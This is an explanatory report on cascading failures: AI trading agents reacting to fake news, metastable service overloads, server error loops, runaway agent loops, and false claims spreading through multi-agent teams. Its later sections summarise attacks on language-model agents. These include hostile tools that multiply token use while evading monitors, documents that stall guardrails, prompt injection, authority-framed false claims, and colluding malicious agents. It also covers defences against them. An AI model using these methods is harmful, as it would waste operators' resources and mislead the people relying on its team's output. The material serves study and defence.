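Agents that behave alike have the same effect as one very large seller. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) found in a simulation that crashes became more likely as forced sell orders grew larger and closer together. In that model, two traders who each place an order every ten seconds have the same effect as one trader who places an order of that size every five seconds. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) points out that agents misled by one post place genuine orders, so an attacker can create the selling pressure without spoofing.

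But similar behaviour can steady a market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which language-model agents gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With all three models tested, two from Anthropic and one from Google, the price stayed closer to the asset's fair value as the agents' share grew, because the agents detected when the price was wrong and traded to correct it. Random traders are a weak comparison, however, because they don't try to correct the price.

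The two sets of results differ mainly in the information the agents acted on. Agents that judge the fair value correctly collectively push the price towards it, but they push it away if they all believe the same falsehood. Wang and Saxena cite a supporting experiment by Ross and colleagues, in which language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models acted more alike. Better models may therefore keep prices more accurate on ordinary days without making the market any safer from a convincing forgery.

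How far these results apply to real markets depends on how many shares the agents hold relative to the buy orders for those shares. Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, but 150,000 small accounts holding different stocks could matter less than 400 large ones holding the same stock. Real agents may also read different sources or act at different times. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes flash crashes and simultaneous selling by similar agents as "mechanistically plausible".

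The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown, according to Wang and Saxena. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's head 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions among AI trading agents. In a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, 72 percent of US banks lacked a way to shut down their AI models in an emergency or a procedure for reporting failures.

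### Do trading halts stop a sell-off?

Exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that stop trading automatically when a price crosses a limit. To prevent chains of stop-loss orders, the CME's rule in 2010 paused trading for five seconds if such a chain would have moved the E-mini price by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6 percent. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new price. A halt interrupts the rounds of selling and gives buyers time to return, which raises b in the formula.

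The price began to recover almost immediately after the pause, but the pause may not have been the only reason. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the data service began to label these reports as late. Traders may have returned because they could now tell which prices were out of date. The pause covered only the futures exchange. For about the next ten minutes, orders for the fund on the Nasdaq exchange stopped following futures prices in the usual way, and the two markets' prices differed widely for about three of those minutes.

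The firms that stopped quoting share prices that afternoon were also using automatic pauses. An exchange-wide halt stops buyers and sellers together, but when a firm that was offering to buy pauses, the market loses a buyer while others continue to sell. A safety rule that protects one firm can therefore make the fall worse for everyone else.

In June 2010, a month after the crash, US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares, and in later years they added moving price bands. The current rule, called Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents trades outside the band and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, none of the 300 runs with a fake headline triggered this pause.

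A common objection to halts is that they can cause the selling they are meant to stop, because traders hurry to sell before trading stops. Suppose g is 0.5 and the market closes after a fall of 7 percent. A shock of 3 percent would normally grow to a fall of 6 percent, too small to close the market. But if fear of the closure raises g to 0.6, the same shock grows to 7.5 percent and the market closes. An attacker who wanted to stop trading could exploit this.

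China's experience in January 2016 fits the objection. A new rule paused share trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 percent and ended it for the day if the market fell 7 percent. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days. The second time, it fell from the first limit to the second within a couple of minutes of reopening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency, so the halts may not have caused the whole fall. In the United States, where the limits are further apart, the market reached the 7 percent limit on four days in March 2020 but never reached the next one, at 13 percent.

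Halts can also work inside the trading agents. Wang and Saxena tested a control that freezes an agent's orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and loss limits that the model cannot override. These controls removed both the crash after the fake headline and the extra fall in the second experiment, and did so under 15 variations of the simulation. None of the 15 academic trading designs they reviewed described such a freeze, and none of the seven with published code enforced a loss limit outside the model. But a loss limit that sells automatically works like a stop-loss order, and *Agentic Trading* lists simultaneous stop-loss selling among the ways similar agents could make a market more volatile.

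## Overload that continues after the attack stops

Share prices recovered within minutes of the false report about the White House, partly because the selling soon ran out. An overloaded online service, however, can stay down for hours after the original problem ends, because its users' software keeps resending the requests that failed. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. An attacker who can start one needs to disrupt the service only briefly to cause a long outage.

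### How a short disturbance becomes a long outage

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second, and its users' software retries each failed request twice. On a normal day, 600 new requests arrive each second and nearly all succeed. If a fault stops the service for a while, every request fails and is retried twice, so the 600 new requests become 1,800 attempts a second. That is almost twice what the service can handle, so it stays down even after the fault is gone. With 300 new requests a second, total failure would produce only 900 attempts, and the service could recover.

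Retries keep the service down only if the overload also wastes the service's work. If the service still gave 1,000 useful answers a second, it would easily keep up with 600 new requests. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker describes requests waiting in a queue for so long that their senders give up before the service answers. The service cannot detect this, so it spends all its capacity on answers nobody is waiting for.

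Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derived a load below which a service always recovers once the trigger has gone:

safe load = C / (w · v)

Here C is the normal capacity, w is the largest factor by which failures can multiply the load, and v is the largest factor by which overload can divide the capacity. In the example, w is 3 and v is 1, so the limit is about 333 requests a second. If overload also halved the capacity, the limit would drop to about 167. Above the limit, the service is vulnerable, meaning it works normally but may not recover from a disturbance.

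| New requests per second | Extra load needed to overload the service | Attempts if every request fails | After the trigger has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 700 | 900 | recovers |
| 600 | 400 | 1,800 | can stay down |
| 900 | 100 | 2,700 | can stay down |

Operators knowingly run services in the vulnerable range, because staying below 333 requests a second would leave two thirds of the capacity idle.

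The trigger must also last long enough for the load to build up, because retries begin only when the first requests time out. At 600 new requests a second, the service recovers if the load has grown by a factor of less than about 1.67 (1,000/600) when the trigger ends.

Huang and colleagues demonstrated this on a real database running on three rented servers. The client software waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. To trigger the overload, the researchers temporarily removed most of the main server's processing power.

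| Successful requests per second before the trigger | Processing power removed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | did not recover |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | recovered |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | recovered |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell by about 90 percent, to 600. The database was still stuck when the test ended, more than seven minutes after the trigger. A longer disturbance makes recovery less likely, so an attacker would not need to hit the boundary between nine and ten seconds exactly.

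### Other sustaining effects

Some services can stay overloaded even without retries. Many services keep copies of popular data in a cache, a fast store that answers most requests in place of the main database. If the cache answers 90 percent of requests, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database, which becomes too slow to answer before the requests time out. The cache refills only from successful answers, so it stays empty and the overload continues.

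At Twitter, a routine that clears unused data from memory sustained an overload. During a test at peak load, requests piled up and filled the memory. This gave the routine more to do, which slowed request processing and caused still more requests to pile up. Engineers reduced the load in several steps, but the share of successful requests was still falling when the load was more than 20 percent below its level early in the test. The service recovered only after a restart, which cleared the backlog. The failure set off internal alerts but was far from becoming a public outage.

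### When an attack qualifies

An attack causes a metastable failure only if the service stays down after all the attacker's traffic has stopped, under a load from genuine users that it handled before the attack. Bronson and colleagues exclude ordinary denial of service from this category because the service recovers when the flood of traffic ends.

The same flood can therefore cause only a temporary overload at night but a metastable failure at midday. In the example, 800 extra requests a second would overload the service whether genuine traffic was 300 or 600 requests a second. When the flood ends, the service recovers at 300 but may not at 600.

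An attacker needs far fewer requests if the overload sustains itself. Keeping the service down for an hour with 800 extra requests a second takes 2.9 million requests. If ten seconds of that traffic are enough to start the sustaining effect, the attacker needs only 8,000, because the users' own software then keeps the service overloaded.

### How common these failures are

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 probable metastable failures and added the case at Twitter. The 22 cases come from 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and the longest took more than three days. Retries sustained over half of the failures. At least four of the 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, were metastable failures.

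The reports list triggers such as faulty configuration changes, software bugs and surges in demand, but do not describe any of them as attacks. They also cannot show how common such failures are, because companies mainly publish reports on severe outages. Several reports gave so little detail that the researchers had to judge whether a sustaining effect was present.

Brooker, an engineer at AWS, thinks the 2021 paper overstated its novelty, since control engineers and people in other fields have long known about similar failures. But he agrees with its central advice to remove the sustaining effect, not just the latest trigger, because many different triggers can start the same failure.

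Organisations can easily make this kind of overload worse while trying to fix other failures. Brooker points out that more retries reduce the error rate on ordinary days, so engineers who watch only that number may keep adding them. After an outage of an Amazon database service in 2014, engineers concluded that servers had given up too early and made them keep retrying. About a year later, endless retries helped to sustain an outage of another Amazon database. Spotify's engineers responded to one failure by recording more detail about failed requests. In the next failure, the extra recording made each retry use more resources and added to the overload.

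### Retry budgets, back-off and load shedding

A retry budget limits retries to a share of new requests, no matter how many requests fail. For the example above, the table compares a retry budget with fixed numbers of retries.

| Rule | Attempts at 600 new requests a second if all fail | Safe load |
|---|---|---|
| Two retries per request | 1,800 | 333 |
| One retry per request | 1,200 | 500 |
| Budget of 10 percent | 660 | 909 |
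| No retries | 600 | 1,000 |

With the 10 percent budget, the software can still retry nearly every request that fails by chance on a normal day. During an outage, it doesn't retry most failed requests, so users see more errors. An attacker's software can ignore the budget, but after the attack stops, only genuine users' software is still sending requests.

With random back-off, each sender waits a random time before retrying, and usually longer after each failure. If 600 requests fail together and the senders all retry one second later, they cause a new surge. If the retries are spread over ten seconds, they add only 60 requests a second. But back-off only postpones retries. If 600 new requests keep arriving every second and senders eventually retry each one twice, the service still receives 1,800 attempts a second. Random back-off therefore works well against a single burst but cannot end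 a long overload unless the senders also slow down their new requests.

Load shedding means rejecting requests before the service spends much work on them. Operators used it in more than half of the outages that Huang and colleagues studied. In the example, they would have to reject about 45 percent of new requests, along with their retries, to bring the load below 333. Operators who don't know how strong the sustaining effect is may shed too little load and prolong the outage. Adding computers also raises the safe load, but if a service loses a cache that normally answers 99 percent of requests, it would need 100 times its usual database capacity.

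A shorter queue can prevent the wasted work. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a service that can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives five. Senders wait five seconds for an answer before retrying, up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned to normal. The service recovered when its queue could hold 35 requests, but when the queue could hold 150, it did not recover in the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation.

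The difference comes from the waiting times. A request at the back of a full queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, so the answer arrives ten seconds too late. With 35 places, the wait is 3.5 seconds, so the service does useful work even when the queue is full. However, a short queue rejects requests during brief surges that a longer one would have absorbed.

Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, want to find such settings before a service fails. A mathematical model identifies risky combinations in seconds, a simulation checks them in minutes, and a test on real cloud computers takes hours. That test reproduced the failure with 150 places, although retries made up a 20 percent larger share of requests than in the simulation. The researchers have modelled up to three services that depend on one another, far fewer than a large cloud provider runs.

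### Servers that answer errors with errors

Two servers can also keep each other busy without any user traffic. If each replies with an error message to any message it cannot parse, and neither can parse the other's error messages, then each error triggers another.

In *Loopy Hell(ow)*, Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024) found about 296,000 internet servers that could take part in loops where two servers keep replying to each other. Many provide basic services such as looking up website addresses or telling the time. An attacker starts a loop by sending one server a single message that appears to come from the other. The servers then generate all the traffic themselves. Even the attacker cannot stop the loop, according to *Loop DoS*, an announcement by CISPA, the German research centre where the discoverers work.

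To keep messages from circulating forever, each message on the internet carries a counter that falls at every step along its route, and network equipment discards the message when the counter reaches zero. This safeguard fails here because each reply is a new message with a fresh counter.

When every message produces one reply, the loop gain is exactly 1, and the loop should end as soon as the network loses a message. If the network loses one message in 10,000, the average loop lasts about 10,000 messages, so these loops are not truly infinite. But an attacker can start many loops at once and restart those that end. Some servers also send several replies to one message. If one server in a pair sends two replies to each message, the traffic doubles on each round trip until the servers or the network cannot carry any more. After ten round trips, it would be about 1,000 times as large.

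To avoid causing harm, Pan and colleagues tested only samples of pairs and stopped each test after about 25 messages. About 95 percent of the sampled pairs of time servers reached that limit, compared with 70 percent of the pairs of servers that look up addresses. Many of the failures occurred because servers had gone offline since the first scan. The tests confirm that the loops start and repeat, but do not show how long they would last or how much damage they would do. At the time of CISPA's 2024 announcement, its researchers knew of no real attack of this kind.

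The best remedy is for servers not to answer error messages, as the standards for the main services already recommend. Some manufacturers have confirmed that their products are affected, but others no longer support older devices that are probably affected too. Fixing one service at a time may not be enough, because Pan and colleagues also created a loop between two different kinds of server in a laboratory test. Limits on the number of replies can end a fast loop, but a slow one may stay below the limit. Network operators could block messages with forged sender addresses, but more than a fifth of the networks examined in a 2019 study that Pan and colleagues cite did not.

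### Language-model agents without a stopping rule

A language-model agent also works in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool, reads the result and chooses again, usually until the model determines the task is finished. If a tool keeps failing, or the model keeps producing answers the surrounding program cannot use, the agent may keep looping until someone intervenes.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 public agent projects for loops that repeat costly actions without an effective limit. Their program reported 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand. The confirmed cases came from 47 projects, or 0.7 percent of those searched. The researchers also checked the results of two other methods and found seven loops that the program had missed, so the true share is probably higher.

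| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after a failure | 17 |
| Repeated use of tools | 16 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 |
| Cycle in a planned sequence of steps | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop | 7 |
| Delegation to or evaluation by another agent | 5 |

In one project, for example, a program kept asking a model for a plan until it received one that it could read and accept, so the loop could end only if the model produced an acceptable plan. Most toolkits for building agents offer a maximum number of steps, but developers had left it out, disabled it or applied it to the wrong part. A ten-turn limit on a conversation, for instance, doesn't stop an outer loop from restarting the conversation.

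Hou and colleagues read the code but did not run the agents, so they measured how often a limit is missing rather than how often an agent has run without end. They assume the attacker can only submit ordinary requests or documents. The attacker would not need to stay connected, because the agent's own errors and retries could keep the loop going.

These loops can become more expensive with every round. Providers usually charge by the token, a small unit of text that models read and write. In 19 of the 68 cases, the agent added each result to the text that the model reads in the next round. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads a total of 55,000 tokens over ten rounds and about five million over 100. The loop may end when the text exceeds the model's limit, but most of the charges will have accrued by then.

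Agents can also keep prompting each other to respond, much like the two servers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a test of language-model agents in a live environment, reports an exchange between agents that lasted nine days. A slow conversation like this doesn't necessarily overload anything, but it shows that a loop between agents can last for days in practice, which a search of program code cannot establish.

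### Attacks that multiply the cost of a task

Three other studies from 2026 examined attacks that target different parts of a language-model system to make it do far more work than a task needs.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a hostile tool that draws an agent into a long series of unnecessary calls. They tested six models in a controlled simulator, using simple tasks that each required one tool. The agents usually still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the answer would notice nothing wrong. Average output per task rose at least 65-fold, and in the most extreme case it rose from 87 to 57,255 tokens. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560.

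Sun, Chen and Li (2026, *When Efficiency Backfires*) tested 33 systems that try a cheap model first and use a stronger, more expensive one only if the first answer seems unreliable. They found that an attacker could force unnecessary use of the stronger model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026, *From Shield to Target*) attacked guardrails, models that check an agent's next action before it goes ahead. They found that a single hostile document could occupy a guardrail long enough to delay other agents that relied on it.

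| Study | Part attacked | Largest increase | When the extra cost ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | tool | output 658 times as long | when the task is complete |
| *When Efficiency Backfires* | choice of model | token cost 2.5 times as high, run time 2.1 times as long | when the system has answered the question |
| *From Shield to Target* | guardrail | delay 148 times as long | when the check ends |

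The extra work in the table eventually ends, so it is not a metastable failure, but it could trigger one because many users share the same computers. In the tests with a hostile tool, other work on the same machines slowed by about half on average, and by 65 percent in one case. A service that normally uses 60 percent of its capacity would be overloaded if that capacity fell by half, and its users' software might then start to retry. That last step follows from Huang and colleagues' model, but the hostile-tool tests did not examine it.

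Systems that try a cheap model first have the same weakness as a service with a cache. If only 10 percent of questions normally reach the stronger model, an operator may provide just enough computers to handle that share. An attack that sent every question to the stronger model would then multiply its load by ten. Sun and colleagues measured the cost of the attacked questions, but not the effect on such a shared service.

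### What step limits can and cannot do

Hou and colleagues recommend limiting the steps, retries, time and stored text in every run. They want the toolkits to apply these limits to the whole loop by default, so that developers do not have to remember to set them.

Such limits also cut off genuine tasks. Suppose each step has a 5 percent chance of finishing the task, so tasks take 20 steps on average. The table shows how many tasks each limit would stop early and how far an attacker could still raise the number of steps.

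| Maximum steps | Genuine tasks cut off | Longest run compared with the average task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 1 times |
| 60 | 5% | 3 times |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5 times |

When the limit stops a task, the work already done is often lost, and a user who restarts the task adds to the load. A program could save its progress and ask a person whether to continue, but an attacker could trigger enough of these requests to overload the people who answer them. A surge of requests has already overloaded Waymo's remote staff by accident.

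A limit on steps also does little to restrict how much each step consumes, so an operator needs a limit on tokens too. In the tests with a hostile tool, both kinds of limit reduced the maximum resource use, but the attack still succeeded with most models by using much of what the limit allowed. Monitoring programs that looked for unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacks, since each step looked like a normal part of the task. Comparing an agent's resource use with that of similar tasks might work better, though Zhou and colleagues suggest this without having tested it.

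Guardrails present a harder choice: whether to let the agent proceed when a check reaches its limit. Letting it proceed means an attacker can get a dangerous action through by making the check too long, but stopping it lets the attacker block legitimate work. A more capable guardrail does not necessarily help, since *From Shield to Target* found that stronger models could spend even longer on the hostile material.

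## False claims that take over a team of language-model agents

A team of language-model agents can finish a task on time and within budget but get it wrong because every agent relied on the same false statement. Each agent has a role, such as planner, programmer or reviewer, and the agents cooperate by passing text. What one agent writes becomes part of the next agent's context, the text its model reads before responding. If the planner writes that a program must use a database that is out of date, the programmer may write code for that database, and the reviewer may check only that the code connects to it. The plan, code and review then agree, but all three rest on the planner's unsupported claim.

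### A single handoff

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied one step of this process. One agent drafted an answer to a question and passed it to a second agent, which also had its own evidence, such as retrieved passages. They compared the second agent's answers with and without the draft, using five models and five sets of questions.

The drafts often helped when the second agent would otherwise have been wrong. But in 297 of the 2,667 cases (11.1 percent) where the agent could answer correctly from the evidence alone, it switched to a wrong answer after reading the draft. For the worst combination of model and questions, the share was 32 percent. The researchers examined 82 of the switches closely and found that the agent had copied the draft's specific mistake in 77 of them.

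The second agent made about as many of these errors when the draft was labeled as unverified tool output, and telling it to prioritize the evidence did not reduce them. Better models wrote fewer wrong drafts, but the second agent still copied some of the remaining mistakes.

Deleting correct drafts lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points, so deleting all drafts would do more harm than good where most are right. A filter that deletes suspicious drafts helps only if more than a certain share of them are wrong, about 66 percent for one set of questions and 94 percent for another.

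### A model of how a claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled what happens when many such handoffs follow one another. In their model, an agent adopts a claim when it states the claim or relies on it in its own output. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i currently holds the claim, its value in the next round is

(1 − δ) · sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) · [1 − Πⱼ(1 − β · aᵢⱼ · sⱼ)]

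The transmission probability β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading one agent that holds it. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The link matrix A has entries aᵢⱼ, which are 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise. The product Πⱼ is taken over all the other agents and gives the probability that none of them passes the claim on.

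While few agents hold the claim, each round multiplies its spread by roughly 1 − δ + β · ρ. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of A, and it measures how strongly the network amplifies what spreads on it. The claim therefore spreads to more agents at first if β · ρ > δ.

Five agents with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5 can be connected in a two-way star, where four workers exchange messages only with a hub, or in a full mesh, where every agent reads all four others. In the star, a claim at the hub passes to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 workers on average, and they return it with a combined strength of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Two steps therefore multiply the claim by 0.16, which is a factor of √0.16 = 0.4 per step. In the mesh, each step multiplies it by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

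| Topology | ρ | β · ρ | Change per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.4 | × 0.9 | dies out |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.8 | × 1.3 at first | grows until about 31% of agents hold it at any time |

The threshold describes the long run, and a short task may end before then. If the claim starts at the hub of the star, the expected share of agents that hold it rises from 20 to 26 percent after one round, then declines. In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the rule predicts that every claim dies out. But the claim only has to last until the final agent writes the result. Xie and colleagues tested a chain of five agents and found that, on average, 92 percent of the agents ended up infected.

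### Doubts about the model

That test used a random codeword instead of a false claim, and an agent counted as infected once its output contained the codeword. The researchers ran each topology 20 times for five rounds and chose the values of β and δ that best matched the average curve. The match was close, but four data points are easy to fit with two adjustable numbers.

The fitted β ranged from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain, while δ was never above 0.025. In the mesh, β · ρ was about 60 times δ, so the experiment was far from the boundary between growth and decline. A meaningless codeword also gives an agent nothing to correct. Logs from attacks that used false claims are better evidence, and the fitted δ in those was also low, at 0.02 or less, which suggests that agents seldom dropped a claim once they had adopted it.

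The formula also assumes that each message is an independent attempt at persuasion. With β = 0.2, an agent that reads the claim from four others has a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, chance of adopting it. If an agent that rejects the first message also rejects every repetition, the probability stays at 20 percent. It could exceed 59 percent if the agent treats four matching messages as independent confirmation.

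An experiment with a more recent model casts doubt on this assumption. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) gave a false claim to one of six copies of xAI's grok-4.3. A third of that agent's neighbours adopted the claim in the first round, whether it had two, four or five of them. In 12 of the 36 tasks, the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped, and in the fully connected team it still reached only a third of the other agents. If each attempt to persuade an agent had succeeded independently at the same rate, with no corrections, the claim would have reached about 69 percent of them. Perhaps copies of one model react alike, so that a given claim persuades either nearly all of them or hardly any.

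Removing links between agents can help stop a false claim from spreading, but agents also use those links to compare answers. Niu and colleagues calculated an example with 32 agents that are each right 65 percent of the time. An agent that takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90 percent of the time. If exposed agents adopt a false claim a third of the time, the claim dies out only when each agent has fewer than 25 neighbours, so 16 to 24 neighbours would meet both requirements. If they adopt it two thirds of the time, no number of neighbours meets both. The calculation again assumes that opinions are independent, and that each extra link adds communication. If an agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, extra links don't change the threshold for the claim to spread.

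### Where the claim enters

Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents with six widely used frameworks (toolkits for connecting agents). They placed a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's standing instructions. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89 percent had in the sixth, LangChain. The reviewers included in several of these teams did not reliably stop the spread. An outsider usually cannot edit an agent's standing instructions, so these figures measure how errors spread more than how easily someone could attack.

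In the two frameworks arranged as stars, a false claim spread much further from the hub than from a worker. In LangGraph, it reached 100 percent of agents when seeded at the hub and 9.7 percent when seeded at a worker. The corresponding figures for CrewAI were 100 and 15.9 percent. One worker is a quarter of a four-agent team, so the figures below 25 percent mean that in many runs even the seeded worker cannot have used the claim, perhaps because the hub never gave it a turn.

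A hub can therefore protect a team from errors that begin elsewhere. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 300 attack cases and ten models, shows a similar pattern for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. When the instructions came from tools or documents, the attack succeeded in 27 percent of cases under a central coordinator and 56 percent when agents took turns in a fixed order. Kavathekar and colleagues nevertheless warn that the coordinator is a single point of failure.

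*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 under central coordination. These factors should be interpreted carefully, because a team can fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent only if that agent fails less than 6 percent of the time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines two kinds of error amplification. One compares error rates, and the other measures the extra computing caused by poor coordination.

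In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word. The agents followed response patterns taken from four language models. Once the population had agreed on a word, the researchers replaced some agents with ones that always used a different word. In the network with the most pronounced hubs, the median share of agents they had to replace to overturn the agreement was 3 percent when they replaced the most connected agents, 16 percent when they chose agents at random and 35 percent when they replaced the least connected.

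For most of the models, a population in which any agent could meet any other was harder to overturn than a sparser network, the reverse of the five-agent example. The difference resembles the one between Watts's threshold model and an epidemic. An agent that follows the majority of its recent partners changes its choice only after repeated exposure, whereas in Xie and colleagues' model one message can be enough. The simulation tested arbitrary conventions, so its percentages do not apply to factual claims that agents can check.

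### Plain and authoritative claims

In a second set of tests, Xie and colleagues inserted the claim through an ordinary message, as an outside attacker might. They stated the claim plainly, made it appear to have official backing, or appealed to a security concern. An attack succeeded if the claim ended up in the team's final result. The table shows the range of success rates across three kinds of task, with 60 runs for each.

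| Framework | Topology | Plain | Official backing | Security concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | chain | 0–3% | 85–97% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | chain | 5–47% | 98–100% | 77–97% |
| LangGraph | star | 0–12% | 100% | 98–100% |
| CrewAI | star | 0–3% | 32–52% | 33–47% |

In the two mesh frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, both kinds of framing succeeded in at least 95 percent of runs. These teams could evidently reject a bare false claim but seldom rejected one that seemed authoritative. LangGraph and CrewAI share a topology but had very different results, so how a framework routes and reuses messages must matter too.

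Kavathekar and colleagues also found false authority highly effective. In one team layout, harmful requests that claimed to come from a trusted person succeeded in an average of 82 percent of cases. Gong and colleagues found that the label on a draft made no clear difference, but they changed only the stated source of an otherwise ordinary answer, while the other two studies gave agents a reason to comply. Gong and colleagues' drafts also contained reasoning, which tended to strengthen the effect of a wrong conclusion. That may be why a plain wrong draft did more damage there than a bare claim did in most of the six frameworks.

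### Why late correction is harder

A false claim is easiest to remove before other work depends on it. If a planner names the wrong database and someone objects at once, only one sentence has to change. Once the programmer has written code for that database and the tester has written tests for the code, a correction contradicts several documents that agree with one another, and an agent that sees them all may treat the correction as the mistake.

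Xie and colleagues call this resistance consensus inertia and measure it by how much contaminated work has accumulated when someone intervenes. The average was 1.0 rounds at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This total can only rise with time, so it shows how much a late correction has to undo but not how often late corrections fail.

### Tracing the ancestry of each claim

Xie and colleagues propose a defence that records where each claim came from and what it depends on. A program intercepts every message between agents, splits it into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed.

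1. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass through.
2. Claims that contradict confirmed ones go back to the sender with the evidence, for correction.
3. Other claims count as uncertain. The fastest mode forwards them with a warning, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all against outside sources.

An uncertain claim does not become trusted just because several agents repeat it. The defence does not change the links between agents, so developers can add it to an existing team.

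The researchers tested it on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and compared it with three alternatives: self-review, in which agents check their own messages before sending them; AGrail, a guardrail that inspects each message; and a control-flow guard, which restricts which agent may act next. The table gives averages over all tasks and attacks.

| Defence | Claim kept out of the result | Claim kept out and task completed |
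|---|---|---|
| Claim ancestry, fastest mode | 89% | 88% |
| Claim ancestry, balanced mode | 93% | 91% |
| Claim ancestry, strict mode | 94% | 93% |
| Self-review | 32% | 32% |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% |

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept out most false claims but usually prevented the team from finishing its work. Self-review did little because the agent that had accepted the claim also checked it. With its ability to block false claims removed, the ancestry defence could still detect them but protected only 3 percent of runs.

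The main figure of at least 89 percent is an average, and protection was much lower in some cases. In LangGraph, the fastest mode protected 58 percent of runs against claims with official backing, and only 20 percent on data-analysis tasks. The strict mode protected 45 percent of LangGraph's runs on general-knowledge questions when the claim appealed to security.

Protection also takes more time and tokens. A task took an average of 150 seconds and about 21,000 tokens in the fastest mode, and 215 seconds and 56,000 tokens in the strict mode, compared with 101 seconds and 13,000 tokens for self-review. In a separate test, teams without any defence needed about 41 seconds and 7,400 tokens. An attacker could make strict checking use even more time and tokens by sending a stream of uncertain claims, much as a hostile document can occupy a guardrail.

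The defence slows a claim but does not stop it, judging by the researchers' own threshold. In LangGraph, the strict mode reduced the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04, but δ also fell to zero, so β · ρ still exceeded δ by 0.07. At that rate, a claim doubles its reach about every ten rounds, which hardly matters in a short task but might in one that runs for days. The fitted values are uncertain because so few agents were infected, and the tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

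*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for cascades without checking individual claims. It monitors how strongly agents influence one another and raises an alarm when that pattern changes in a way typical of a cascade. The program adds less than 1 percent to the running time, but an operator still has to stop the messages it flags.

### When teams resist errors

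Reviewer agents failed to stop the spread in Xie and colleagues' tests but did better in another study. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six team designs on 1,356 attack cases, each with one malicious agent. Among the designs with complex interactions, those with a critic, an agent assigned to find faults, were generally more secure. CAMEL, where the critic's messages went in one direction only, was the most resistant. Topology alone did not predict which teams would resist. For example, almost every framed claim had succeeded against Xie and colleagues' version of CAMEL.

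CAMEL resisted attacks partly because it was weak at the task. Without any attack, it solved 41 percent of the mathematics problems, while the other designs solved 69 to 74 percent. A team that often fails to carry out legitimate instructions will also fail to carry out some malicious ones. In one version of CAMEL, the critic was the most dangerous agent for an attacker to control.

Kavathekar and colleagues report a similar ambiguity. In most tests, agents that secretly cooperated achieved their goal only 2 to 16 percent of the time. But the teams almost never refused. They usually attempted the harmful task and failed, and sometimes one of the two conspirators succeeded.

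A defence that works against one kind of attack can fail against another. In An and colleagues' tests, repeating the original task after each message made hijacking attempts less successful but some attempts to extract confidential data more successful. Their own defence, which removes everything from a message that the task does not need, cut the success rate of hijacking in AutoGen from 93 to 8 percent. It cut the success rate of attempts to spoil the team's work with misleading information only from 96 to 83 percent, because a false claim about the task looks like something the task needs.

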